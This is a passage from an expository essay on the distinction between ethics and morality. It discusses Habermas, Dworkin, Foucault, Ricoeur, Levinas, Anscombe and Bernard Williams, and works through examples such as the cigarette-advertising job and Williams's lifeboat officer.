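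Habermas says that participants must be willing to revise how they describe themselves and others, so the father has to listen when somebody speaks for the child. This would help with a father who has never thought about it, but not with one who listens politely and still sees nothing wrong, since he has broken no rule of argument. He lacks the ability to see what matters to a child, and Habermas treats such abilities as part of a person's values.

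The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that few critics defend Habermas's sharp distinction between ethics and morality. Matthias Kettner calls it a matter of "terminological fiat". Rainer Forst, its main defender, starts from the justification that people owe one another. Someone who explains her career need only show that it makes sense for her, but someone who wants to bind others by a rule owes them reasons they could not reasonably reject. Putnam's example is less of a problem for Forst's version than for Habermas's, because Forst doesn't require moral words to be free of values. Habermas conceded something similar when he spoke of a remnant of the good at the core of the right.

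### Which answer comes first

Even if the two questions differ, moral answers may not always take priority. Charles Taylor gives the good priority over the right, and Paul Ricoeur also puts the aim of a good life before the moral norm, though he uses the norm to test the aim.

In *Once again*, the English version of a 2019 lecture, Habermas (2021) defends the priority of morality by returning to Hegel's contrast between morality (*Moralität*) and ethical life. He agrees with Hegel that citizens behave well reliably only where they share a way of life and trust one another. But he denies that this gives ethical life priority for the citizens themselves. He asks why citizens outraged by an injustice should adapt their standards to an idea of the good that their institutions supposedly already embody.

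Habermas thinks Hegel made two mistakes here. Hegel judged a community as an observer, when the people who have to live in it should judge it. He also couldn't conceive that institutions might deceive people with reasons. Karl Marx could, because he saw that those who control an economy can keep good reasons from circulating. Habermas concludes that the protest of injured people must be able to overrule a community's picture of itself. He adds that people from different cultures may develop a new solidarity, which no government could produce by law, by struggling together against injustice.

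Habermas's argument about protest is a strong one against letting a community's values silence its victims. It does less to show that moral norms must override a person's own deepest aims. A painter who neglects a minor obligation to finish her life's work isn't using a community's authority against anyone. She may still be acting wrongly, but the argument doesn't explain why her work could never outweigh the obligation.

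Habermas also admits that the separation weakens the motive to be moral. Believers could once hope that a right life would lead to salvation. Without that hope, a person may know that there are no good reasons to act immorally and still do so, because insight alone motivates people only weakly.

### Dworkin: living well and having a good life

Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, wanted morality to connect with people's aims for their own lives. His *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011) takes its title from an ancient Greek saying that the fox knows many things, but the hedgehog knows one big thing. Dworkin's one big thing is the unity of value, the claim that true values never conflict and always support one another. In a review of the book, the British lawyer and historian Jonathan Sumption called this exceptionally broad for a single idea.

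*Morality and Happiness*, an essay in The New York Review of Books that Dworkin adapted from the book, defines moral standards as those for treating others and ethical standards as those for living one's own life. Dworkin knows that many people use the words more loosely. He says they will still have to mark the distinction in some other way to ask whether the wish to live well gives people a reason to care about what they owe to others. His distinction is therefore substantive, since that question would remain whatever words people used.

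On what Dworkin calls the austere view, virtue is its own reward and needs no other justification. He finds this view coherent but sad, because it makes morality resemble a mountain that people must constantly climb and might wish would crumble. He doesn't want to justify morality by self-interest either, since people's desires, however enlightened, can't create a duty. He avoids both positions by treating ethics as an ideal of how people should live, whatever they happen to want. He can then connect morality with ethics without making morality depend on anyone's desires.

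He also separates having a good life from living well. A good life is one that turns out well. A person lives well if he strives for a good life within the limits of human dignity. An artist who gives up a comfortable career to attempt a radically new style may fail and have a worse life as a result, but Dworkin thinks he may still have been right to try. A Medici prince who gains culture and pleasure by murder and betrayal may have a good life without living well.

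Dworkin values a life mainly as a performance. He says a brilliant dive keeps its value after the ripples die away, and a life can be an achievement in the same way, whatever it leaves behind. This lets him explain why someone who drifts through life without close friends, challenges or achievements has failed at something, even if he enjoyed his life.

The distinction allows him to admit that morality can make a life worse. A poor man may have to refuse a job in cigarette advertising that would make him prosperous, and most people would say he would lead a better life if he took it. Dworkin agrees that refusing may deprive the man of a good life. But he thinks living well matters more, and that the man can't live well if he acts immorally.

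Hurka (2011), in *Ronald Dworkin, Justice for Hedgehogs*, replies that this begs the question. He contrasts Dworkin with Sidgwick, who thought that what would make a person's life go best might differ from what he ought to do all things considered. On that view, the prince chose badly with regard to other people but well with regard to himself. Dworkin can say that he means something richer by "living well", but then he has assumed that the ethical ideal includes morality rather than shown that it does.

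A review of Dworkin's *Justice for Hedgehogs* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* raises another difficulty. If honesty and respect for others have objective value, they ought to be part of a good life as well as of living well. Dworkin leaves them out of the good life, so the old conflict between morality and self-interest returns as a conflict between living well and having a good life.

### From one life to every life

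Dworkin's account of dignity has two principles. Self-respect requires a person to take his own life seriously and to recognise that it is objectively important that he live well. Authenticity requires him to take responsibility for deciding what would count as success in his life, and to live by that decision.

Dworkin uses self-respect to argue from ethics to morality. A person who respects himself thinks it matters how he lives, and that he would be making a mistake if he stopped caring. So he thinks his life has an importance that doesn't depend on his wishes. If he traces that importance to something everyone shares, such as having a life to lead, he must grant that every life is equally important. If he claims that his own life matters more, he has to say what is special about him, and Dworkin thinks he will find no adequate answer. Someone who treats other lives as unimportant therefore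 can't consistently respect his own.

The argument works well against people who think their race or nation makes their lives more valuable than other people's. They do claim that their lives are objectively more important, and Dworkin is right to demand a reason.

The argument works less well against someone who makes no such claim. Hurka points out that "objective" has two senses. A reason may be objective because it doesn't depend on what a person wants, or because it applies to everybody, and the first doesn't imply the second. A father has a reason to attend his daughter's wedding even if he would rather stay at home, but a stranger across the street doesn't. Similarly, an egoist can hold that each person ought to live well, whether or not he wants to, and that each person's only task is his own life. He doesn't rank his life above other people's. Hurka says that on the most common reading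 Aristotle held such a view, taking each person's ultimate goal to be his own flourishing.

Dworkin offers an answer of sorts in his essay, where he says that living well is not important just to us but "just important". An egoist who agrees with this cannot confine the importance to himself. But he doesn't need to agree, because he can explain all his own pride and regret by saying that his life is his to live. Dworkin's answer therefore assumes the claim in dispute.

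Dworkin can still appeal to people who already see their lives as he does. Someone who thinks others have reason to admire his life as an achievement can hardly deny that their lives may be achievements too. But comparing lives to performances raises a doubt about whether all lives matter equally. Some dances are better than others, and if lives matter as performances, the better lives might matter more.

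The Notre Dame review of *Justice for Hedgehogs* draws a distinction Dworkin needs here, between two kinds of respect. People earn appraisal respect by what they achieve, and it comes in degrees. Recognition respect is due to anyone with a life to lead, however well they lead it. Dworkin bases self-respect on recognition, so he can say that a failed artist's life is as important as a successful artist's. That makes equality plausible, but it leaves the value of brilliant performances doing little to support equality.

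### From equal importance to duties

Even if every life is equally important, it isn't obvious what people owe one another. A woman can recognise that a stranger's life matters as much as hers and still spend most of her time and money on her own. Dworkin thinks authenticity permits this, because each person has a special responsibility for their own life. The duty to help a stranger depends on how grave the danger is, how much of a burden helping would be and how directly the person who could help is faced with the need. Walking past someone dying on the pavement shows an indifference to human life that failing to help a distant stranger need not show.

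The duty not to injure people is stricter, because someone who deliberately injures another person takes over decisions about a body that isn't his. A shopkeeper who loses customers to a better competitor is also harmed, but nobody has wronged her, because people can't lead their own lives without sometimes getting in each other's way.

Dworkin denies that his view is a compromise between equal importance and personal responsibility. In a talk at the Carnegie Council (2011), he compared the search for values that fit together to solving simultaneous equations, where the solution must satisfy both. Hurka asks how this differs from weighing two independent principles, which would lead to the same familiar duties. For the duty of aid, the practical difference is hard to see. The reviewer for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* also questions the contrast between aid and injury, because refusing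 help one could easily give seems to disregard another person's dignity too.

### Priority or mutual support

If a norm against promoting harmful products passes (U), Habermas would say that the man must refuse the cigarette job, and that he thereby loses prosperity, a real ethical good for him. Dworkin would say that he loses a better life but keeps what matters most, the chance to live well. *Liberal equality political not erinaceous* (2013) describes a family of views, opposed to Dworkin's, on which morality and living well can conflict and morality always or normally overrides a person's own good. Habermas's view belongs to this family.

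Dworkin and Habermas also differ in the order of their reasoning. Dworkin looks for accounts of living well and of morality that can each guide people's understanding of the other. He thinks the search never ends, and that nobody is likely to reach a complete fit. Habermas brings in ethical considerations earlier, when a norm is being tested. The people who would have to obey the norm take part in testing it, so their hopes for their own lives count. A norm that required everyone to give away all but the bare necessities would probably fail, because hardly anyone could accept its effect on their life. People must still decide whether a valid norm fits a particular case, but they can't set it aside because it conflicts with something they value.

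Habermas risks making morality supreme merely by definition, since he defines moral norms as the ones that nothing can outweigh. Dworkin may reach harmony between living well and morality only by adjusting his account of living well until it includes everything morality demands. He told his audience at the Carnegie Council that they might suspect him of stretching concepts to fit, as Procrustes stretched his guests to fit a bed, and asked them to judge whether the resulting accounts are plausible. That is a fair test, and his account is not very plausible in the case of the prince, since it is easier to say that the man did well for himself and terribly by others.

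Habermas and Dworkin also disagree about whether ethical questions have true answers. Dworkin thinks the contented man who drifts through life is mistaken about how to live, though the state must let him decide for himself. Habermas would have the man work out who he is and who he wants to be, and any answer would hold only in light of his history and commitments. A society might give people the same liberties on either view. But Dworkin, unlike Habermas, thinks a friend who tells the man he is wasting his life can be right even if nothing in his own outlook supports her.

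Neither Habermas nor Dworkin relies on Kant's idea of a freedom outside the natural world. Habermas agrees with Kant that people are free when they bind themselves by norms they see to be right, but he places this freedom in public argument among people with particular histories. Hurka reports that Dworkin treats whether determinism rules out responsibility as a question of value, which depends on the best moral understanding of responsibility. A determinist will ask why a value judgment should settle what people can control.

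### Duties to oneself

Kant thought that people have a moral duty to perfect themselves. Neither Habermas's morality nor Dworkin's has an obvious place for such a duty. Habermas says that moral questions concern relations between people, so a woman who neglects her gift for music faces no moral question unless someone else depends on that gift. Any regret she feels is ethical rather than moral. He also treats values as less binding than moral duties, so on his view she has failed to do something worthwhile but not something required.

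Dworkin makes ethics more demanding than Habermas does. He thinks people have a categorical ethical responsibility to live well, which binds them whether they want to or not. They can't owe it to themselves, he argues, because a person who is owed something can normally release whoever owes it, as a lender can forgive a loan, and nobody can release himself from the responsibility to live well. He concludes that people have this responsibility simply because they are self-conscious creatures with lives to lead.

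Dworkin's argument about release isn't decisive. Many philosophers think that nobody can validly consent to become a slave, yet a slaveholder still wrongs the slave in particular. If some claims can't be given up, a person might have such a claim on himself. But this objection makes little difference to Dworkin's main point, that people can have responsibilities in how they live their own lives. Those who define ethics as what is optional and morality as what is required will have no word for these responsibilities.

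Habermas would have Ana ask two questions. The first is whether the life abroad suits the person she is and wants to become, which only she can decide. The second is whether she must stay, which depends on norms that everyone concerned could accept. A rule that binds daughters but not sons would fail, since daughters have no good reason to accept it. The norm of keeping promises would pass, and if it fits her case, the job can't outweigh it. Dworkin would say that giving in to the town would betray her responsibility for her own life, and that treating her father's fate as unimportant would betray the self-respect that this responsibility rests on. She would have to interpret her promise with both in mind. If she promised that he would have good care, she might arrange it from abroad. If she promised to be there herself, leaving might give her a better life, but she would not be living well.

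## Foucault and Ricoeur: moral rules and the shaping of a life

Dworkin thought that people have a responsibility to live well, which they owe to nobody, not even themselves. Michel Foucault (1926–1984), a French philosopher and historian, also connected ethics with a person's own life, but he used the word for the relationship people have with themselves when they try to live by any rule, including rules about duties to others. Paul Ricoeur (1913–2005), another French philosopher, used it for the aim of living a good life, which he thought comes before moral rules and is sometimes needed to correct them.

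### Code, conduct and self-formation

In the introduction to *The Use of Pleasure* (1984), the second volume of his *History of Sexuality*, Foucault distinguishes three aspects of morality. The first is the code, meaning the values and rules that families, churches and similar bodies recommend to people. The second is conduct, meaning how far people obey the code, bend it or ignore it. The third, which he calls ethics, is the way people form themselves as subjects who act by the code. Ethics is therefore one part of morality for Foucault, whereas writers who use "ethics" for the whole question of how to live treat morality as a part of ethics.

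The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michel Foucault* gives the example of a woman who accepts that she should be faithful to her partner. She keeps the moral rule by not having affairs, and her ethics is what she does to make herself able to keep it. She might stop working late with a colleague once she notices how much she looks forward to it.

Binoche (2020), in *De l'ascétisme à l'ascétique*, points out that Foucault soon drops conduct from the scheme and works mainly with the contrast between the moral code and people's exercises on themselves. Foucault calls these exercises "ascetics" and avoids "asceticism", which suggests Christian penance. The Greeks had in mind something more like an athlete's training.

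Foucault needed this contrast because of what he found in ancient books about sex. In a 1983 interview, *On the Genealogy of Ethics* (1997), he admits that he had started from other historians' clichés about tolerant pagans. In the ancient authors he found nearly the same rules that Christians later taught: people should have sex rarely, because it strains the body; husbands should be faithful to their wives; and men should not touch boys. Plato and the late Stoics both taught versions of these rules, and Christians made some of them stricter but kept the same themes. A historian who compared only the codes would therefore find little change over several centuries, although Greek citizens and Christian monks understood themselves very differently.

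### One rule, several ethics

Foucault divides the relationship to oneself into four aspects. The rule that a husband should be faithful to his wife can illustrate them all.

*Ethical substance* is the part of himself that a person has to work on. A husband may think that fidelity concerns what he does, what he wants or what he feels. Foucault suggests that people now care most about feelings, so a man may think an affair doesn't matter if he has good feelings toward his wife. For the classical Greeks, the substance was acts, together with the desire and pleasure that went with them. The Greeks asked whether a philosopher who loved a boy touched him. Augustine, the Christian bishop, worried about what kind of desire he had felt for a friend when he was eighteen.

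The *mode of subjection* is the way a person comes to recognise a rule as binding on him. In a speech written for him by the Athenian writer Isocrates, Nicocles, the ruler of Cyprus, explains that he has always been faithful to his wife because he is a king, and someone who rules others has to show that he can rule himself. A late Stoic is faithful because he is a human and rational being, and a Christian because divine law commands it.

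*Ethical work* is what a person does to himself to keep the rule. According to Foucault, Xenophon thought a man became a good husband by learning his role in the household, including what authority he had over his wife and what he should expect of her. Seneca and Epictetus recommended exercises unrelated to this role, such as going without food for two or three days to make sure he could control himself. A Christian had to examine his thoughts, because Satan might have put them there and made them look as if they came from God.

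The *telos*, or goal, is the kind of being a person hopes to become. Nicocles wanted the self-mastery that would make him fit to rule. The Stoics also wanted self-mastery, but as rational beings among others who were masters of themselves. Christians wanted purity and immortality.

The four aspects influence each other, but they can change separately. The Stoics changed the reason for fidelity and the exercises that went with it, while the ethical substance stayed much as it had been in classical Greece.

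Whether these are different ways of following one rule depends on what counts as a rule. Foucault says that no man in classical Greece had to be faithful to his wife, and that fidelity was a choice for a small elite who wanted a beautiful life and a good reputation. "Be faithful if you want people to admire you" is what Kant called a hypothetical imperative, while the Stoic's rule is categorical. Kant would call them different rules and say that only the Stoic's is moral. Foucault's claim that the rule stays the same holds if a rule is simply an instruction about what to do, since Nicocles, the Stoic and the Christian all follow the same instruction.

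Kant also looked beyond outward behaviour, but he thought only one motive had moral worth. For Foucault, "I must do this because I am rational" is one mode of subjection among several, and he describes how the Stoics slowly arrived at it. This history doesn't show that the Stoics were wrong, because people can be slow to notice a good reason. Foucault's "code" is a morality in the descriptive sense, and his method can't settle whether any code is valid.

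Foucault's ethics also requires someone who can work on himself. In his books of the 1970s, he had argued that social practices and power make people the subjects they are, so many readers were surprised when he began to write about people forming themselves. He later said that he had insisted too much on power, and that people are formed but also form themselves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says he never explained clearly how these two ideas fit together. But the ancient exercises don't seem to need a freedom outside the natural world like Kant's, since a man whose past has fixed everything he will do can still fast for two days and gain better control of his appetite.

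### Self-mastery and other people

Foucault also thought his history could be useful to people who no longer based their ethics on religion. He asked why a lamp or a house should be a work of art but not a person's life. Jean-Paul Sartre had told people to be authentic, but Foucault thought this brought back the idea of a true self to live up to, and he preferred to say that people must create themselves. In 1984 he said that morality as obedience to a code had disappeared, and that the search for an "aesthetics of existence", a life with a beautiful form, must take its place.

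Critics see no binding reason in Foucault's account to choose a beautiful life over a selfish one, and no way to tell which lives are beautiful. Their worry applies to Nicocles, who is faithful to his wife so that people will accept him as king, not out of regard for her feelings.

When interviewers asked Foucault whether the Greeks offered an attractive alternative, he said no. He said Greek sexual ethics belonged to a society with slaves, where women's pleasure had no importance, and he called its obsession with domination "quite disgusting". He asked whether people could now have an ethics of pleasure that took account of the other person's pleasure, but he didn't work one out.

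One defence of Foucault is that self-mastery protects other people because, as the Greeks believed, a man who cannot control his desires is likely to become a tyrant. This isn't convincing, since a man can be temperate in everything and still own slaves. A better defence relies on Socrates, whom Foucault admired. Socrates looked after his own soul, but he also questioned other people about how they lived and told them the truth at some risk to himself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a person who takes up such a life must be able to give reasons for thinking it fine and beautiful, and must demand reasons from others. That rules out mere self-indulgence, though a confident egoist may also have reasons.

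The objection is much weaker against Foucault's classification than against his hopes for an aesthetics of existence. In the classification, ethics exists alongside a code, which can specify what a husband owes his wife. If the code has disappeared, however, the reasons for treating others well have to come from a person's relationship with himself, and Foucault never showed that they could.

### Ricoeur: the aim of a good life

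Ricoeur makes care for others part of ethics from the start. *Ethique et morale* (1990), an essay that condenses his book *Oneself as Another* from the same year, uses "ethics" for the aim of a life lived through actions that people consider good. It uses "morality" for obligatory norms that are presented as universal and constrain people. Ricoeur associates ethics with Aristotle and morality with Kant. He argues that ethics comes before morality, that the ethical aim must nevertheless pass through the sieve of the norm, and that people may return to the aim when norms lead to conflicts they cannot resolve.

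Garcia (2025) quotes Ricoeur's definition of the ethical aim in *Oneself as Another*: "aiming at the good life/ with and for others/ in just institutions".

People wish for the good life, as in "may we live well!", before anyone commands it. Ricoeur connects this wish with self-esteem. He says people can esteem themselves for their ability to act for reasons and their ability to start something new in the world. He admits that this could lead to self-absorption, but thinks people cannot esteem themselves for these abilities without recognising that others have them too.

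Ricoeur calls care for particular people *solicitude*. It is easiest between friends, who value each other equally. When someone looks after a sick person, the carer seems to do all the giving, but Ricoeur thinks the sick person's gratitude can restore some reciprocity.

But most people will never meet each other, so the aim must extend to institutions, which distribute rights, incomes, responsibilities and power. Ricoeur counts justice as part of ethics because people have a sense of it before they have any theory or legal system. He observes that people usually come to the subject by complaining, "It's unfair!"

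### Why the aim needs norms

Ricoeur argues that violence makes morality necessary, even though ethics already includes other people and justice. When two people deal with each other, one often has power over the other and can make that person a victim through influence, deceit, theft or rape, or even torture and murder. A wish to live well together is not enough to guard against these dangers, so morality takes the form of prohibitions such as "you shall not kill" and "you shall not lie". Ricoeur sees these prohibitions as the form solicitude takes in response to violence.

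This is a good reason to have norms, and it explains why so many of them are prohibitions, but it is less clear that it makes ethics prior to morality. The prohibition on killing also binds a man who cares for nobody, and his victim's claim against him doesn't depend on his aims. Ricoeur could reply that norms are there for such people, and that the victim matters because she too can act and hope to live well. But a Kantian can accept that she matters for this reason without calling the reason an aim.

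Ricoeur finds a moral counterpart to each part of the ethical aim. The wish for a good life has to meet Kant's demand that the principle a person acts on could hold for everyone. Solicitude becomes respect for persons as ends in themselves, which Ricoeur thinks Kant introduced to make up for the emptiness of the universal law. The sense of justice becomes a set of principles, and Ricoeur's example is the American philosopher John Rawls.

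Rawls imagines people choosing principles for their society without knowing what place they will have in it. He argues that they would choose equal basic liberties and allow economic inequalities only if everyone could expect to benefit. They would therefore prefer the arrangement in which the smallest share is as large as possible. Rawls intends this procedure to produce justice without assuming any view of the good life, and so to preserve the priority of the right, which Habermas also defends.

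Ricoeur doubts that Rawls's argument can work without an earlier sense of justice. Rawls checks his principles against people's considered convictions, for example that religious intolerance is wrong, and adjusts both until they fit. Ricoeur thinks these convictions can be reduced to the Golden Rule, not to do to others what one would not want done to oneself. He is probably right that Rawls starts from convictions. But the Golden Rule is a prohibition, so Ricoeur's argument shows that theories of justice depend on earlier beliefs about how to treat people, not that those beliefs are about the good life.

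### When norms conflict

In Sophocles' play *Antigone*, Antigone buries her brother although King Creon has declared him an enemy of the city. Ricoeur thinks that Antigone and Creon each identify so completely with one duty that they cannot see the other. Such conflicts require what he calls practical wisdom, a judgment that no rule can supply about a particular situation.

Ricoeur works through a case about doctors in prisons, which came up in a discussion at Amnesty International. A doctor has a duty to care for patients, but prison damages their health and freedom. He can insist on everything his oath requires and risk losing access to the prisoners. Or he can accept the constraints of the place, making the fewest exceptions compatible with respect for himself, for others and for the rule. Ricoeur says that there is no further rule for choosing between these rules.

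He also mentions the truth that doctors owe to the dying. *Paul Ricoeur and the Challenges of Autonomy while Dying* describes the doctor's task as balancing medical accuracy against consideration for the patient, whose expectations about her life change when she hears the news. Suppose a doctor tells a woman everything in her first five minutes in his office, including how many weeks she probably has left. He has kept the rule of truthfulness but has paid little attention to her. If he instead tells her that she will recover, he spares her distress for a while but deprives her of the chance to decide how to spend her remaining time.

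A considerate doctor can often avoid both mistakes by telling her that the illness is serious, asking what she wants to know and answering her questions truthfully as she asks them. This hardly needs an exception to the rule against lying, which leaves him free to choose when and how to speak. The case is harder when she asks directly whether she is dying and he believes that the answer will crush her. Kant would not let him lie. Ricoeur allows for an exception in principle, but care for the patient doesn't obviously favour one, since she may need to trust him in the weeks ahead.

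Practical wisdom relies on conviction, so it may be open to Hegel's complaint that a person can be equally certain of a sound principle and of his own self-will. Ricoeur has two safeguards. A person reaches conviction only after testing his aim against norms, and he should consult a small group of people who hold different views and respect one another. In politics, public debate has the same role when a nation must decide, for instance, whether security or liberty comes first. These safeguards make self-deception less likely, though a group of prison doctors could still talk one another into cooperating with cruelty.

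Ricoeur applies the same approach to disputes between human rights and respect for cultural differences. He thinks Western claims about human rights mix universals with the habits of the cultures that first stated them, and that other cultures may hold universals the West has yet to recognise. He thinks only a long discussion between cultures can separate the universals from the local habits. On this view, a rule may begin as local custom and still prove valid for everyone, though nobody can be sure of that in advance.

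Foucault would ask Ana what she has to work on (perhaps her resentment of her father, or the upbringing that stops her treating the job as a real option), why she accepts the duty to stay, how she could change herself, and what sort of person she hopes to become. He would not tell her whether to go abroad, and two daughters who stay could give entirely different answers to his questions. Ricoeur would count both the job and her father's care as parts of the good life she is aiming at. He would then test that aim against her promise, since her father depends on her and is easy to exploit. If keeping the promise to the letter would ruin her life, she should look for another way to respect it, and she should talk to her father and people she trusts before deciding.

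### Levinas

Ricoeur asks whether it would be better to begin with care for the other person than with self-esteem. Emmanuel Levinas (1906–1995), a French philosopher born in Lithuania, begins with the other person. For him, ethics is the demand that another person makes on me simply by being there, before I have agreed to anything, and morality consists of the social rules that follow from it. People need these rules because the demands of many others compete. In an interview that My Jewish Learning published as *Responsibility in the Face of the Other*, he says that ethics is "against nature" because it forbids a person's natural will to put his own existence first. Levinas's account avoids the objection to Foucault, but it describes the demand without arguing for it, so someone who doesn't feel it gets no further reason to care.

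### A distinction without a history?

Monique Canto-Sperber, a French philosopher who edited a large dictionary of ethics and moral philosophy, treats the two words as synonyms. *Comment devons-nous vivre* ("How should we live"), a review of the dictionary, says that the dictionary makes human life with others a moral question in its own right. If she is right about the words, the French contrast may be only a recent habit. French speakers also have a motive for preferring "éthique", because *faire la morale à quelqu'un* means to lecture somebody about his behaviour.

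This is correct as a point about words, and Ricoeur concedes that nothing in the etymology or history of the two words requires the distinction. He adopts it by convention. His usage predates 1990. A note in Renaud (2024) quotes an earlier essay, published in English in 1974, in which Ricoeur already speaks of an ethics that comes before the morality of obligation. Other French philosophers drew the distinction differently. Gilles Deleuze, for example, used "morality" for judging life by transcendent values, ones that stand above it.

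The habit may be recent, but Ricoeur took the ideas from Aristotle and Kant, and he could state all three of his claims using "aim" and "norm" instead. Foucault could likewise say that the code stayed much the same while people's relationship to themselves changed. If they gave up the words "ethics" and "morality", they would lose only the impression that they were making the same distinction. Nicocles has an ethics in Foucault's sense even if he cares only about his throne, but he has one in Ricoeur's sense only if he also wants a good life with and for his wife.

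## Bernard Williams: morality as one narrow part of ethics

Ricoeur put ethics before morality, but he thought people need moral norms to guard against violence. The British philosopher Bernard Williams (1929–2003) also treated ethics as the wider field, but argued that people would be better off without morality. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), he uses "morality", or "the morality system", for one particular way of thinking about obligation and blame, so he didn't mean that people should stop keeping promises or helping strangers.

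### Socrates' question

Williams starts with a question that Plato has Socrates ask, "How should one live?" He prefers it to "What is our duty?" and "How can we be happy?" because those take more for granted. A person can ask what he should do from an ethical point of view, or for the sake of his family or his bank balance, but he still has to ask what he should do all things considered. Moral considerations are only part of what bears on the answer.

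Williams denies that "should" and "good" each have a moral sense and a nonmoral one. Some philosophers claim that they do, and object that nobody can answer Socrates without knowing which sense he meant. Someone who says "he is a good man" may mean that the man is morally good, or that he would be good to take on a military raid. This doesn't show that "good" has a separate military sense, and Williams thinks it doesn't show that the word has a separate moral sense either.

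Williams declines to define exactly what counts as an ethical consideration, and he thinks a vague boundary does no harm. He includes obligations and the duties that go with a job or a relationship. Only people who accept the morality system need a sharp line between the moral and the nonmoral, because they give moral considerations an authority that no others have.

### Anscombe and the missing lawgiver

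Elizabeth Anscombe, another British philosopher, had already questioned that authority in *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), which recommended that philosophers drop the ideas of moral obligation and moral duty, if that is psychologically possible. She objected to a special "moral" use of "ought", in which the word sounds like a verdict of guilty or not guilty. She accepted the ordinary use. A machine ought to have oil because it runs badly without it, and people can say in much the same way that a man ought not to cheat his grocer.

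She explains this use historically. Jews, Stoics and Christians believed that God's law requires people to be virtuous. Christianity was dominant for so long that ideas of being bound, permitted or excused became part of everyday language. When many people stopped believing in a divine lawgiver, they kept the language. Anscombe compares this to a society that has abolished and forgotten its criminal law and courts but still calls people criminals. She says the moral "ought" has only a "mesmeric force" and no longer expresses a real concept.

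Kant thought that rational beings could give the law to themselves. Anscombe finds this absurd because a legislator needs superior power over those who must obey. She compares it to calling each decision a man makes a vote, which he always wins by one to nil. She offers Aristotle as proof that ethics can do without the idea of a moral law. He could call an act unjust or disgraceful, but he had no general term like "wrong" for everything that a law of conduct forbids.

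Anscombe's history doesn't prove that moral obligation is an empty idea, because the idea may have acquired a new basis. In the same way, a family that has lost its faith may go on resting on Sundays because its members find they need the rest. Williams examines whether obligation has such a basis. The law of a state applies to people because the state has power over them, and God's law applied because God applied it. Kant's law applied because every rational being had a reason to apply it to himself. Williams thinks that people who no longer accept Kant's argument can only answer that the moral law applies to others because "we apply it".

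### How the parts lock together

Williams calls his chapter on the system "Morality, the Peculiar Institution", borrowing a euphemism for slavery in the American South. He thinks Kant gave the purest account of the system, but that philosophers didn't invent it. In his view, it is at least part of almost everyone's outlook.

For someone who accepts the system, a moral obligation is a conclusion about what to do in a particular situation. It has to be something he can do, or he must think again. Suppose a woman has promised two friends to be with them during their operations, and the hospitals schedule both for the same hour in different cities. If she is obliged to go to one and obliged to go to the other, it seems to follow that she is obliged to go to both. She can't do that, so she is really obliged to keep at most one of the promises. People who accept the system therefore conclude that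 obligations can never really conflict.

The British philosopher David Ross called the defeated promise a *prima facie* obligation, meaning a candidate for her actual obligation. On his view, she may owe the disappointed friend some compensation. Williams finds it unclear why she should, if she has done everything she was obliged to do. For the same reason, she has nothing to reproach herself for. She may feel bad, but people in the system call this regret and don't count it as a moral feeling.

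Williams rejects the conclusion that obligations can't conflict. In the ordinary sense of the word they obviously do, and people often mention their obligations because two of them clash. He also holds that "ought implies can" is true only of an "ought" that settles what a person is to do now.

People are blamed for breaking obligations, so someone who breaks one for a good reason needs an excuse. The only excuse sure to work within the system is that he had another, stricter obligation. Williams puts this as "only an obligation can beat an obligation". In his example, someone has promised to visit a friend but gets a unique chance to do something significant for an important cause at the same hour. He may reasonably decide to help the cause. To avoid blame, however, he has to say that he was obliged to help, and a particular obligation is supposed to follow from a general one. The general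 obligation is hard to identify, because he isn't obliged to do everything he can for the cause. He is left claiming that people must assist important causes on especially favourable occasions.

Once people accept general obligations like this one, there is nearly always something they ought to be doing. A man who wants to spend the evening at the opera may think that he might do more good elsewhere. To justify going, he then needs an obligation of his own, and he may invent a duty to himself, which Williams calls fraudulent.

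Moral obligation is also inescapable, since a person can't excuse himself by saying he would rather not belong to the system. Inescapable obligation would be unfair if people could be blameworthy for things outside their power, so only voluntary acts deserve blame. Fairness is therefore also a reason to hold that people can always do what they are obliged to do.

### Obligation as one consideration among others

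Williams thinks the idea of obligation has a purpose, whereas Anscombe thought it was empty. People need to be able to rely on others not to kill or use them and, to some extent, not to lie to them. One way to secure this is to bring people up to give certain considerations a high priority when they decide what to do, or never to think of some actions at all. Williams says nobody feels easy with a man who remarks, in a discussion of business rivals, that his side could of course have them killed but should rule that out from the start.

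In an emergency, people's general concern for others' vital interests becomes an obligation for whoever comes across the person in danger. Promises let people rely on each other even about things that may not matter much in themselves. It may make little difference whether a man visits on Tuesday or Thursday until he has promised to come on Tuesday.

If obligations matter because of the interests they protect, other things can matter too, and something important enough may occasionally outweigh an obligation. The man with the cause can then say that helping it mattered more than his visit, without claiming that he was obliged to help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) presents this as a refutation of the idea that moral obligation is inescapable. That conclusion is a little hasty, because a rule can serve people's interests and still work only if they don't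 keep weighing it against everything else. Promises would be of little use if people reconsidered them whenever something better came up. Williams allows for this by giving obligations a high priority, and in the most serious matters a virtually absolute one. He therefore disagrees with defenders of the system mostly about lesser obligations, such as the promised visit.

Kant might reply that moral obligation has a special force, which people notice when they conclude that they simply must do something. Williams agrees that people reach such conclusions, but he denies that they are always moral. An artist may conclude that she must finish a work, and someone under attack may conclude that he must defend himself. A person who does something heroic may feel that he has no alternative, while recognising that nobody could demand it of others or blame them for not doing it. Kant thought that an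 unconditional "must" could not depend on desire. Williams thinks it can express a desire, provided that the desire is essential to the person. If he is right, the feeling that one must do something is no evidence of a moral law.

### The driver and the painter

According to Williams, what a person has done can matter ethically even if he did it involuntarily. For example, a driver kills a child who runs into the road, though he was driving carefully and could not have stopped. Nobody blames him, but he will probably feel something that a horrified passer-by would not, because he was the one who did it. Williams calls this feeling *agent-regret*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that telling the driver he shouldn't feel bad because it wasn't his fault would be obtuse, even if correct. Williams finds the same thought in the story of Oedipus. Hegel excused Oedipus because he acted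 in ignorance, but Williams thinks people still understand Oedipus's horror, because what someone has done has authority in the story of his life, even when he didn't intend it.

The encyclopedia gives a harder case. After a shipwreck, an officer in an overcrowded lifeboat beats off drowning people with an oar to keep the boat from sinking. He saves as many lives as anyone could, and afterwards the memory torments him. If obligations can't conflict and he fulfilled the one he had, he has broken no obligation, and a consistent defender of the system seems to have to tell him that his anguish is irrational, which would be a terrible thing to say. But it doesn't follow that he was obliged to let the people climb aboard. A defender could say that he did nothing wrong and that anguish is a fitting response to having had to do it. A defender who says this concedes a good deal to Williams, because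 it allows the officer a moral feeling about his own act that has nothing to do with blame.

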